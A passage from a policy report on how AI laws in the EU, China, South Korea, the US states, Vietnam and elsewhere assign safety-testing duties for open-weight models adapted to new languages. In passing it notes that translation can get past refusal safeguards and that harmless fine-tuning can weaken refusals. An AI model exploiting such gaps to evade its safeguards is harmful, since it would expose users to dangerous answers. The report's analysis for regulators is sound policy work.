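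For companies that want more certainty, the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that developers of commercial models state in the licence that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider. An adapter who signs such a licence should take that clause seriously, although a contract can't determine how the Commission or a court will interpret the Act.

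### What a provider has to do

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

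A developer that becomes a provider by adapting a model has to supply this documentation only for its own modification. If a Basque project based on Llama passed the threshold, which is unlikely, it would describe its Basque training and summarise its Basque data, while Meta would remain responsible for documenting Llama.

None of these duties requires safety testing. The technical documentation must describe the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, but Article 53 doesn't specify which tests to run or in which languages. A provider could apparently report scores for reading comprehension and arithmetic but nothing about refusals.

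The Act requires model evaluations, including adversarial testing, only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact. One list in the Commission's FAQ seems to extend the evaluations to every provider, but elsewhere the FAQ describes them as additional duties for systemic-risk models. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula above, which is below the threshold. The model rules therefore do not require the original developer or the adapter to test refusals for most of the models that language projects adapt. OpenEuroLLM could offer Prelude 9B with no refusal behaviour and still comply with those rules.

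Anyone who adapts a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original model's training compute takes on the full set of safety duties. They must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Even these duties concern large-scale harm, so it is doubtful that they would require a test of health advice in Maltese.

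### Which licences qualify for the open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to write either kind of documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

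Apache 2.0 and MIT meet these conditions, but Meta's Llama licence does not, though Llama is often called open source. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released needs separate permission from Meta. The Commission doesn't name Llama, but it lists limits based on the number of users as an example of a disqualifying restriction, because an open licence must guarantee that the developer won't use its intellectual property to restrict use or charge for it. The limit disqualifies the licence even for a Basque or Macedonian project that will never have 700 million users, because the exemption depends on the licence and not on who uses it.

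Because Meta can't claim the exemption for its Llama models, it has to document them for companies that build on them, which helps adapters. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 doesn't have to provide this documentation. Companies building on Llama may have to wait for it, because Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1. The disadvantage for adapters is that a derivative of Llama must keep Meta's terms, so an adapter that became a provider couldn't claim the exemption either.

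Google's terms for Gemma 2 and 3 are harder to classify. The Commission allows safety-related limits on use where a model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the limits are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. Many of Google's bans could meet these conditions. But Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, which is much harder to reconcile with an open licence. A licence that allows only non-commercial research, like the one for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, clearly doesn't qualify as open.

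The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, whether by charging for commercial use, offering the model only on a paid or advertising-funded platform, or collecting users' personal data for profit. Optional paid support doesn't affect the exemption, as BioDiritto notes, and neither do transactions between very small businesses.

These conditions could discourage original developers from adding a useful licence term, one that requires adapters to test refusals in the new language before releasing a derivative. Orrick warns that extra contract terms can put a licence's open-source status at risk. A testing clause might count as one of the permitted safety terms, but the Commission describes those as limits on dangerous uses, not as conditions for publishing a model. A cautious developer would probably recommend testing in the model card instead, and adapters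 would not have to follow that recommendation.

### Changes that nobody has to document

Suppose a Maltese company downloads a Gemma 4 model, which Google released under Apache 2.0, and trains it further on 500 million tokens of Maltese. Google is exempt from the documentation duties if its release meets the other conditions. The company has used far less than a third of Google's compute, so it isn't a provider and has no documentation duties either. A clinic that wants to build a chatbot on the Maltese model has no right under the model rules to learn how it was trained or whether anyone tested it.

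Starting from Llama would help only a little. Meta would have to document Llama and keep the documents up to date throughout the model's life. But the Commission counts later training as part of that life only if the provider does it or has it done on its behalf. If an independent company made the Maltese version, Meta wouldn't have to document the change, so its documents would describe the original Llama and not the model the clinic uses.

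This gap follows from combining the rules on later training with those on modifiers, though the Commission doesn't point it out. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real value chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. Language adaptation is a good example, because the organisation that knows most about the final model often has no legal role.

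The Commission wanted to avoid burdening thousands of people who fine-tune models. A full set of technical documents would be too much for a volunteer group, but the recital on modifications already limits a modifier's duties to describing what it changed. Stating the starting checkpoint, the new data and any safety tests would take perhaps a page, and the one-third rule exempts most people who adapt models from even that.

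### Duties for chatbots

The rules for AI systems depend on what a service does, not on how much compute went into its model. In these rules, "deployer" means only an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that buys a finished Latvian chatbot and puts it on its website is a deployer. A bank that builds the chatbot itself from an adapted model and runs it under its own name is the system's provider and has more duties.

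Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. EM Law (2026), a British law firm, explains that the notice must be clear and accessible and appear no later than the first interaction. An English notice on a chatbot for elderly Latvian speakers would probably not meet this requirement.

Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound in a form that computers can detect. *AI Transparency*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market in August. A marking method that changes how a model chooses its words may need retuning when an adaptation changes the tokenizer or the language, and whoever builds the system has to check that the method still works.

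Some duties fall on deployers. Lexgo's *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations* (2026) lists deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest among the subjects of Article 50. A town council that publishes Basque notices on such matters must disclose that a model wrote them, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't remove any of these duties. The Act generally exempts open-source systems, but not those that are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or fall under Article 50. Article 50's transparency rules protect people only from being deceived about what they are dealing with, so a chatbot could comply with them by saying in Maltese that it is an AI and still explain how to make a poison.

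### Prohibited practices

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI, including placing on the market a system that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. These bans apply in every language, but few developers who adapt models build such systems.

A newer ban comes closer to requiring refusals. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The recitals, the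 explanatory part of the law, mention refusal training, prompt filters and classifiers as possible measures.

This rule has no compute threshold and can apply to open-source releases. It covers images, video, audio and similar material, so most text-only derivatives fall outside it. But a company might connect a Maltese chatbot to an image generator and rely on the chatbot to reject abusive requests. If the chatbot refused these requests in English but regularly failed to do so in Maltese, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the result, since researchers have known since 2023 that translation can get past safeguards. In practice, the company would have to test the service in Maltese.

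### High-risk uses in public services

The Act's most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. Many of these are systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. A system that reads and ranks applications for housing support is high-risk, but a chatbot that explains in Basque how to apply is probably not.

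The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and test the system before release against measures that suit its purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act doesn't mention tests in particular languages, but if a system's purpose is to assess applications written in Basque, results from English applications would be poor evidence that it works. These rules therefore come closer than any of the model rules to requiring tests in the user's language, but they mainly concern whether the system does its job accurately and fairly, not whether it refuses harmful requests, such as those about weapons.

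The European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the rules on shared responsibility, sets out when someone other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a benefits office that bought a general chatbot and began using it to rank claims would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had not trained a model.

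A substantial modification is one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If a firm fine-tunes an English recruitment tool to read Latvian applications, and the tool's maker never planned for Latvian, the firm has probably made a substantial modification, even if the training took only an afternoon. Because the test depends on what changed rather than on how much compute was used, it suits language adaptation much better than the one-third rule.

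The original provider then has to help the new one. The AI Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider owes no help if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many developers will presumably say so in their terms.

Article 25 also partly fills the documentation gap. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule would require a volunteer group that had published a Maltese model to sign such an agreement with any company that used it to screen job applicants. This seems hard to put into practice, because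 the company can download the weights without telling anyone. More realistically, careful companies will choose models from suppliers who are willing to sign.

None of these rules apply yet. The AI Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess systems weren't ready, according to the European Union's recitals. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the delay the most significant change in the amendment. The rules will apply to uses listed in Annex III from December 2027, and to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028.

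### Enforcement since August 2026

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are mainly aimed at providers. If a derivative stops refusing harmful requests in Maltese and training its adapter took less than a third of the original model's compute, the Commission has no obvious provider to pursue for the change. The Commission's explanation of what changed in August concentrates on companies with the most advanced models, so small adapters are unlikely to be a priority.

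National authorities supervise most AI systems, and breaches of the transparency rules can bring fines of the same size. The table draws on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which contains the amended timetable, and *Article 111*, which explains the rules for models and systems already on the market.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
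| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot disclosure, marking of content by new systems, fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of content by older systems, bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products |
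| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters most for adapted models in government. A benefits office that introduces a Basque ranking system in the autumn of 2027 could run it unchanged for almost three years before it has to meet the high-risk requirements. Other EU laws on data protection, consumer rights and product safety apply in the meantime, but none of them was written to address a model's refusals.

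## What the law outside the EU requires of adapted models

Laws outside the EU differ in what triggers a safety duty. China regulates services offered to the public. South Korea, California, New York and Illinois apply their safety rules only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, while Vietnam and Kazakhstan base their rules mainly on how people use a system. Most national-language projects use far too little computing power to fall under the first kind of rule, and the laws based on use contain little about harmful answers. Only China has a safety test that covers each language a service supports, and many of the harms the test lists are political.

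### Services offered to the public in China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses such AI to offer text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. A university or company that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads "the public" broadly, so a customer service chatbot probably counts as offered to the public even if its developer sold it only to a bank, and a trial version with enough testers may count too. The Measures also cover foreign companies that serve users in mainland China, and companies that put their own interface around someone else's model. A developer who adapts a model and only uploads the weights is probably not offering a service, so the duties would fall on whoever turns the weights into a chatbot.

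The heaviest duties apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which probably include most general chatbots. Providers of these services need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the authorities (Library of Congress, 2023).

A guide from Guangzhou's city government sets out the procedure for filing a model. The company assesses the model, then submits its report, test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. It also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with the service's extra content controls and one without. Provincial officials test the model and pass the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. The account without controls is especially useful for testing a derivative, because it shows whether the model itself still refuses harmful requests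 or only the filter blocks them.

Services that directly call a model another company has already filed can use a lighter procedure, called registration, which doesn't require a safety assessment report. A travel company that sends customers' questions to Alibaba's Qwen service could use this procedure. A company that downloads Qwen's weights, trains them on Tibetan and runs the result itself isn't calling the model that Alibaba filed, so it would probably need a full filing. The guide doesn't mention fine-tuning, though, and local officials may be more lenient about small changes.

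By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services in China had completed filing and 481 had completed registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Another 72 filings and 49 registrations followed in March and April. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its July 2026 bulletin that the first phase of one enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, though the bulletin's summary doesn't separate unsafe answers from other offences.

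### China's test in every supported language

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, describes what a provider should test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 kinds of harm, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all of them. This percentage is based on the model's answers before any other processing, so a provider can't reach 90 percent by adding a guard model.

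According to an appendix, there should be at least 2,000 test questions for checking answers in general, at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Each set must "fully cover each language supported by the service". An earlier technical document, which CSET translated in 2024, had the same minimums but no language requirement. Providers must also have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important updates, which would surely include teaching a model a new language.

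No other law discussed here comes as close to requiring local-language safety tests, but the appendix is marked "for reference". The "T" in the standard's number also means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, although it was written to support filing. It sets no minimum number of questions or pass mark for each language, so if 5 percent of the questions were in Uyghur, a model that failed all of them could still score 95 percent overall. A provider that leaves Uyghur off its list of supported languages has no reason to test it, even if the chatbot answers Uyghur questions.

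The list of harms poses a separate problem, because a Tibetan model could do well on the test by avoiding much of Tibetan history. Seventeen of the 31 harms concern discrimination or what the standard calls socialist core values, and they include inciting separatism and harming the national image. The questions that a model should answer are meant to limit such avoidance by covering China's political system, beliefs and ethnic groups. Under the 2024 document, a model could refuse no more than 5 percent of these questions and had to refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden ones. But a model could still meet both limits while repeating the official position on every permitted question.

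The 2024 document also required providers that built on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. That ruled out Llama unless someone had filed it. The main text of the new standard drops this clause but requires providers to give users summary information about the models in their service. That would make it harder to launch a model like HUMAIN M3 without mentioning its Chinese base.

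### Thresholds for compute and revenue

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" systems, those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* combines the threshold with other risk-based criteria, so a model that meets the threshold might still not qualify.

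California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. An adapted model's total therefore includes the compute used to train its base model. The EU's one-third criterion instead compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model.

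Even when the base counts, language projects remain far below the line. The table uses the same formula as the EU guidelines.

| Derivative | Base model, FLOP | Added training, FLOP | Total as a share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa model, 4 billion parameters | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 0.1% |
| SEA-LION v3, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 0.7% |
| Latam-GPT, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.4% |

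CENIA would have had to train Latam-GPT on more than 220 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over 700 times as many as it used. If it had started from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, the total would have reached only about 37 percent of the threshold.

If a volunteer trained a base model already above 10^26 FLOP on a few million words of Khmer, the result would be a frontier model under California's law. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. The volunteer would have used only a tiny fraction of that, so the duties would probably stay with the original developer. South Korea's rule also refers to cumulative compute, but it is less clear who would owe the duties there.

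California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for anyone adapting the largest models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes that threshold as 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. Latam-GPT's further training used about 1/240 of that, so the bill wouldn't have covered projects like it either.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Rakuten's revenue easily exceeds the threshold, but adapting a much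 smaller model doesn't make a company a frontier developer under these laws.

These thresholds suit the harms that legislators had in mind. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people. The harm from a chatbot that recommends a poisonous remedy to individual Hausa speakers is unlikely to meet that definition, although the total could be considerable. However, the California legislature also found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need additional legislation, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

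### Smaller duties without a compute threshold

Some rules in South Korea and California apply to small projects. A company that offers generative AI to Korean users must tell them in advance that it uses AI and label the output, unless the use of AI is obvious or the company uses the system only internally. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to the law firm Shin & Kim. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the government has promised to suspend fines temporarily.

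South Korea also has rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care. According to Cooley, they require a plan to protect users, human oversight and records of the safety measures taken. A hospital chatbot based on a small adapted model could come under these rules, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A foreign developer that adapts a model and has few Korean users probably wouldn't need a representative in the country. The draft decree set the thresholds for needing one at 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or a daily average of a million Korean users, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

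A separate California law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system to the public in the state. The law also applies to a "substantial modification" of an existing system, as CalMatters notes, and defines that term to include fine-tuning that materially changes performance. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot to be much better at Tagalog and offers it to Californians would therefore have to describe the Tagalog data, but would not have to disclose whether the chatbot refuses harmful requests in Tagalog.

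### Vietnam and the use of a system

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, refers to adapters more directly than most laws do. The official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model and directly controls the method, data or parameters. A "provider" puts a system into use under its own name, regardless of who built it, and a "deployer" uses a system in its professional or commercial work.

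The provider has most of the duties before launch. It must classify its system as high-, medium- or low-risk, prepare a dossier if the risk is medium or high, and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. Under an implementing decree, this classification applies to AI systems and not to models, unless a model is a component of a particular system. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, by Nam Dương, gives the text. A company that builds a chatbot on a Hmong or Khmer model must therefore classify the chatbot, while the team that uploaded the model has nothing to classify.

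The law also requires a deployer who modifies a system in a way that creates new or higher risks to work with the provider to reclassify it. A significant change to a high-risk system also requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Because these duties depend on risk, they could apply to a cheap fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals. But someone would first have to notice that the refusals were gone, and the law doesn't require a test for this.

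Vietnam's official list of high-risk AI systems took effect in August 2026. Many of its entries are narrow, as LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows. In health care, the list covers surgical systems and robots, so a chatbot that advises pregnant women isn't high-risk. In education, it includes tools that supply self-study content on a large scale from uncontrolled sources. Several entries cover systems used in ethnic policy, such as those that score applications to decide who is eligible for support. An adapted model that reads applications in a minority language could be part of such a system.

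A general chatbot is more likely to be medium-risk, a category for systems that people could mistake for a human or whose output they could mistake for human work. The provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI and be ready to explain its safety measures to inspectors. Serious incidents must be reported at every risk level. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours for urgent incidents and five working days for others.

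After a serious incident, developers must also fix, suspend or recall the system. An adapter can release corrected weights but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider, the developer or others, subject to any agreement between them. Fine-tuners count as developers, so an adapter could receive such a claim. This gives adapters a financial reason to test their models and document the results, but only when someone uses those models in a high-risk system.

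An earlier draft of the law, VIBonline's *Du thao Luat Tri tue nhan tao* (2025), defined general-purpose models, applications built by fine-tuning them, and systemic risk. The final law defines none of these. It promises state support for large language models in Vietnamese and the country's minority languages, but doesn't require safety tests in any of these languages.

### Kazakhstan, Brazil and Chile

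The Republic of Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence*, signed in November 2025, has no separate role for someone who modifies a model. It places nearly all duties on the "owners and holders" of AI systems. They must classify their systems by risk, keep documentation, manage risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), and ensure that a system's output complies with Kazakh law. A bank that runs a Kazakh version of Llama is clearly a holder, but it is much less clear whether the team that trained that version is also an owner of the bank's system. Khamidullina similarly criticizes the law for not distinguishing foreign suppliers such as OpenAI from local integrators and system owners, which makes it hard to decide who is liable for damage.

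The risk classes also fit chatbots poorly, because they depend on what would happen if a system broke down or stopped working. A chatbot that nobody relies on could count as minimal-risk even if it readily explains how to make a poison, because switching it off would harm no one. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse suits chatbots better, since people predictably ask them for harmful things.

The law requires people to create and operate AI systems without discrimination on several grounds, including language. This general principle could support testing in local languages, because a public chatbot that is safe in Russian but gives dangerous answers in Kazakh arguably treats Kazakh speakers worse. The law sets no test or threshold for this, so the principle would become a duty only if a regulator or court made it one.

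Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, number 2338/2023, in December 2024, and Chile's government proposed one in May 2024. Both bills sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Under such rules, the requirements for Latam-GPT would depend more on how a court or school uses it than on how CENIA trained it.

### Voluntary guidance

Several countries with active language projects rely mostly on advice. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI encourages testing but doesn't require it. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, issued a guide to AI governance in 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties, and India's guidelines of the same year rely largely on existing laws. Indonesia has an ethics circular from 2023. Nigeria's national strategy and the African Union's continental strategy are policy plans that don't bind developers.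 The African Union treats language mainly as a question of inclusion and calls for more data in African languages. More data would help adapters, but the strategy doesn't require them to test anything.

Singapore's regulator ran a red-teaming exercise that tested a SEA-LION model in regional languages, but Singapore does not require models to pass such an exercise before release.

The table compares the binding laws.

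| Jurisdiction | Instrument and status | What triggers the duty | Main duty for an adapter | Language requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures, in force since 2023, with a recommended standard from 2025 | Offering a service to the public | Probably a full filing with safety tests, if it runs the service | Test questions in each supported language |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP for the strictest safety duties; public or high-impact use for others | Notice and labelling, if it runs the service | None for safety tests |
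| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | None at current project sizes | None |
| California | Training-data law, in force since January 2026 | Public release or substantial modification | Publish documentation about the data | None |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier model and revenue above $500 million | None at current project sizes | None |
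| Illinois | SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developer | None at current project sizes | None |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Risk of the system's use | Respond to serious incidents; possible reimbursement claims | None for safety tests |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, signed in November 2025 | Owning or holding an AI system | Manage risks, if it runs the system | General ban on discrimination by language |

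### One chatbot in three countries

Suppose AI Singapore publishes its Llama-based SEA-LION model with 8 billion parameters. A company in Seoul downloads it, fine-tunes it on medical questions in Vietnamese and sells it to a group of clinics in Hanoi. The clinics offer it to patients as a chatbot under their own name.

No AI law in Singapore requires AI Singapore to test the model before release. AI Singapore has to pass on Meta's licence terms, which don't require testing either. Meta's model card leaves safety in unsupported languages, such as Vietnamese, to developers who adapt the model.

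The Seoul company has to pass on Meta's terms as well. The model's total compute is less than 1 percent of South Korea's threshold, so the rules for high-performance AI don't apply. If the company serves only patients in Vietnam, the Korean duty to inform users probably doesn't apply either. If it also offered the chatbot to Vietnamese workers in South Korea, it would have to tell them they were using AI, and the chatbot's medical purpose might make it subject to the rules for high-impact systems.

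In Vietnam, the clinics are both provider and deployer. The chatbot isn't on the high-risk list. If it is medium-risk, the clinics must prepare a dossier describing its purpose, users, main input data and risk measures, and notify the ministry through a national portal. Tilleke and Gibbins reported in June 2026 that the portal had not yet opened. The clinics must also tell patients that they are talking to an AI, and report serious incidents.

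The Seoul company is a developer under Vietnamese law because it fine-tuned the model for use there. AI Singapore fits the same definition, but the law covers foreign organisations only if they take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It is unclear whether posting weights on a public website is enough. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the special liability rule for high-risk systems doesn't apply. The patient would have to bring a claim under ordinary civil law, probably against the clinics first.

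No AI law expressly requires anyone in this case to check whether the model refuses harmful requests in Vietnamese. The closest requirement is the dossier, in which the clinics must describe how they manage risks, but they could do that without testing refusals. If they offered the same chatbot to the public in mainland China, they would probably need a full filing, and China's standard would call for test questions in Vietnamese if the service supported that language.

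### Duties under general law

Older laws often apply to an adapted model sooner than AI laws do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information about fares that its website chatbot had given a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal applied the ordinary rules on negligent misrepresentation, under which the chatbot's training compute was irrelevant. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a bank in Nairobi or Lima would be unwise to expect a chatbot's poor Swahili or Quechua to excuse a misleading answer.

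Data protection law can apply before an adapter has trained anything. Latam-GPT's sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires, and such documents can contain names, addresses and medical details. An adapter may need a legal basis for using them, even if the resulting model is too small to be covered by any AI law. In Vietnam, the provider of an AI system that processes personal data can use the assessment required by data protection law in place of the AI risk dossier. This saves work, but a privacy assessment won't show whether the model gives instructions for making a weapon.

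Speech offences are harder to plan for because they vary so much. In Thailand, insulting the monarchy carries 3 to 15 years in prison, so a deployer in Bangkok may block all discussion of the royal family, even though benchmark annotators can disagree about criticism of it. If that restriction is built into the model's weights, users in other countries who rely on the same derivative could get refusals designed for Thai law. Putting such restrictions in the local service instead is safer for free expression.

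### Conditions on public money

Governments pay for many language models, so they can set conditions that general law doesn't. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, for example, subsidises organisations that deploy AI models in fields such as health, education and public services. Its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) sets the subsidy at up to half the contract price, with a limit of 5 million yuan, and requires the model service to have been filed with the national regulator. The subsidy also covers private installations. China's Interim Measures exempt systems that don't serve the public, so a buyer whose own use is exempt can still need a filed model service to qualify for the subsidy.

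Vietnam offers support with fewer safety conditions. Small companies and research groups can receive vouchers to use computing power, shared data and models in Vietnamese or minority languages. The state also helps small companies pay for conformity assessments and gives them free templates and self-assessment tools. The law leaves the details to the government, which could add a test in the relevant language as a condition for the vouchers.

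Vietnamese public agencies must also write and publish an impact assessment, leaving out secrets and personal data, when they operate an AI system that is high-risk or has a significant effect on human rights, social equality or the public interest. An agency that used a Hmong chatbot to explain land rights might well have to identify its risks in public. The law doesn't require the agency to test the chatbot in Hmong first, but it would be hard to write an honest assessment without doing so.

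## Who should have to test an adapted model

Few laws require anyone to test how an adapted model answers in its new language. A government that wanted to require such testing would have to decide what triggers the duty and who does the testing. It could assign the work to the original developer, the adapter, the deployer or a public body, or divide it among them.

### The original developer

A law could require companies such as Meta and Google, which can afford it, to test each open-weight model in many more languages before release. Everyone who builds on the model would benefit. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give an economic reason for placing duties on the original developer: one company can often add a safeguard more cheaply than a thousand downstream companies can. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*,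 argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. Such laws would exempt nearly every project that adapts a model to a language.

The original developer tests a model before anyone adapts it, so the original scores can't predict how adaptation will affect refusals, as the opposite results for Gemma and Qwen showed. One possible solution is to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, but Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no method for this and doubt anyone will develop one soon.

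Developers of open-weight models also have little control over them after release. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list duties that a law could place on original developers, such as vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and withdrawing access. They acknowledge that many of these are impractical for open models, and that developers might respond to such duties by forbidding changes altogether.

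A developer can still learn a lot from a few trial adaptations. Google could fine-tune Gemma on harmless examples in twenty languages, test the resulting models and publish the findings with the weights. Small trial runs like the Purdue team's are cheap. Williams and colleagues propose that developers study likely modifications. They cite American food-additive rules, which require manufacturers to give directions that keep food producers within safe limits. For an open-weight model, the directions could state which training settings weakened the model's refusals and in which languages.

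### The adapter

Whoever adapts a model is well placed to test it, because they made the change, usually know the language and can compare the model before and after training. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy with generic drugs, whose makers must show that their product is equivalent to the original. A similar rule could require adapters to show that their derivative is at least as safe as the model they started from. That standard would be too lenient for languages that the original handled badly. For example, a derivative could match the small Qwen3.5's poor safety score in African languages and still be dangerous.

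The main objection to making adapters test their models is that an adapter may be a group of five volunteers. Compliance costs fall hardest on small organisations, and Williams and colleagues expect that some would give up, while others would ignore the rules because enforcement is unlikely. CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, warned against broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* adds that ordinary developers can use fine-tuning to reduce bias and toxicity without much computing power. Stability AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in light rules, but some of the evidence supports its point.

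If volunteers abandon a Hausa model, Hausa speakers will probably keep using the unadapted one. AfriqueQwen scored higher for safety in African languages than the original Qwen model of the same size, so a rule that prevented its release would probably have left people with a less safe model. In Portuguese, however, fine-tuning on harmless data made Gemma far more willing to answer harmful requests. The case against heavy duties is therefore strongest for languages the original model barely handles, and weak for those it already handles well.

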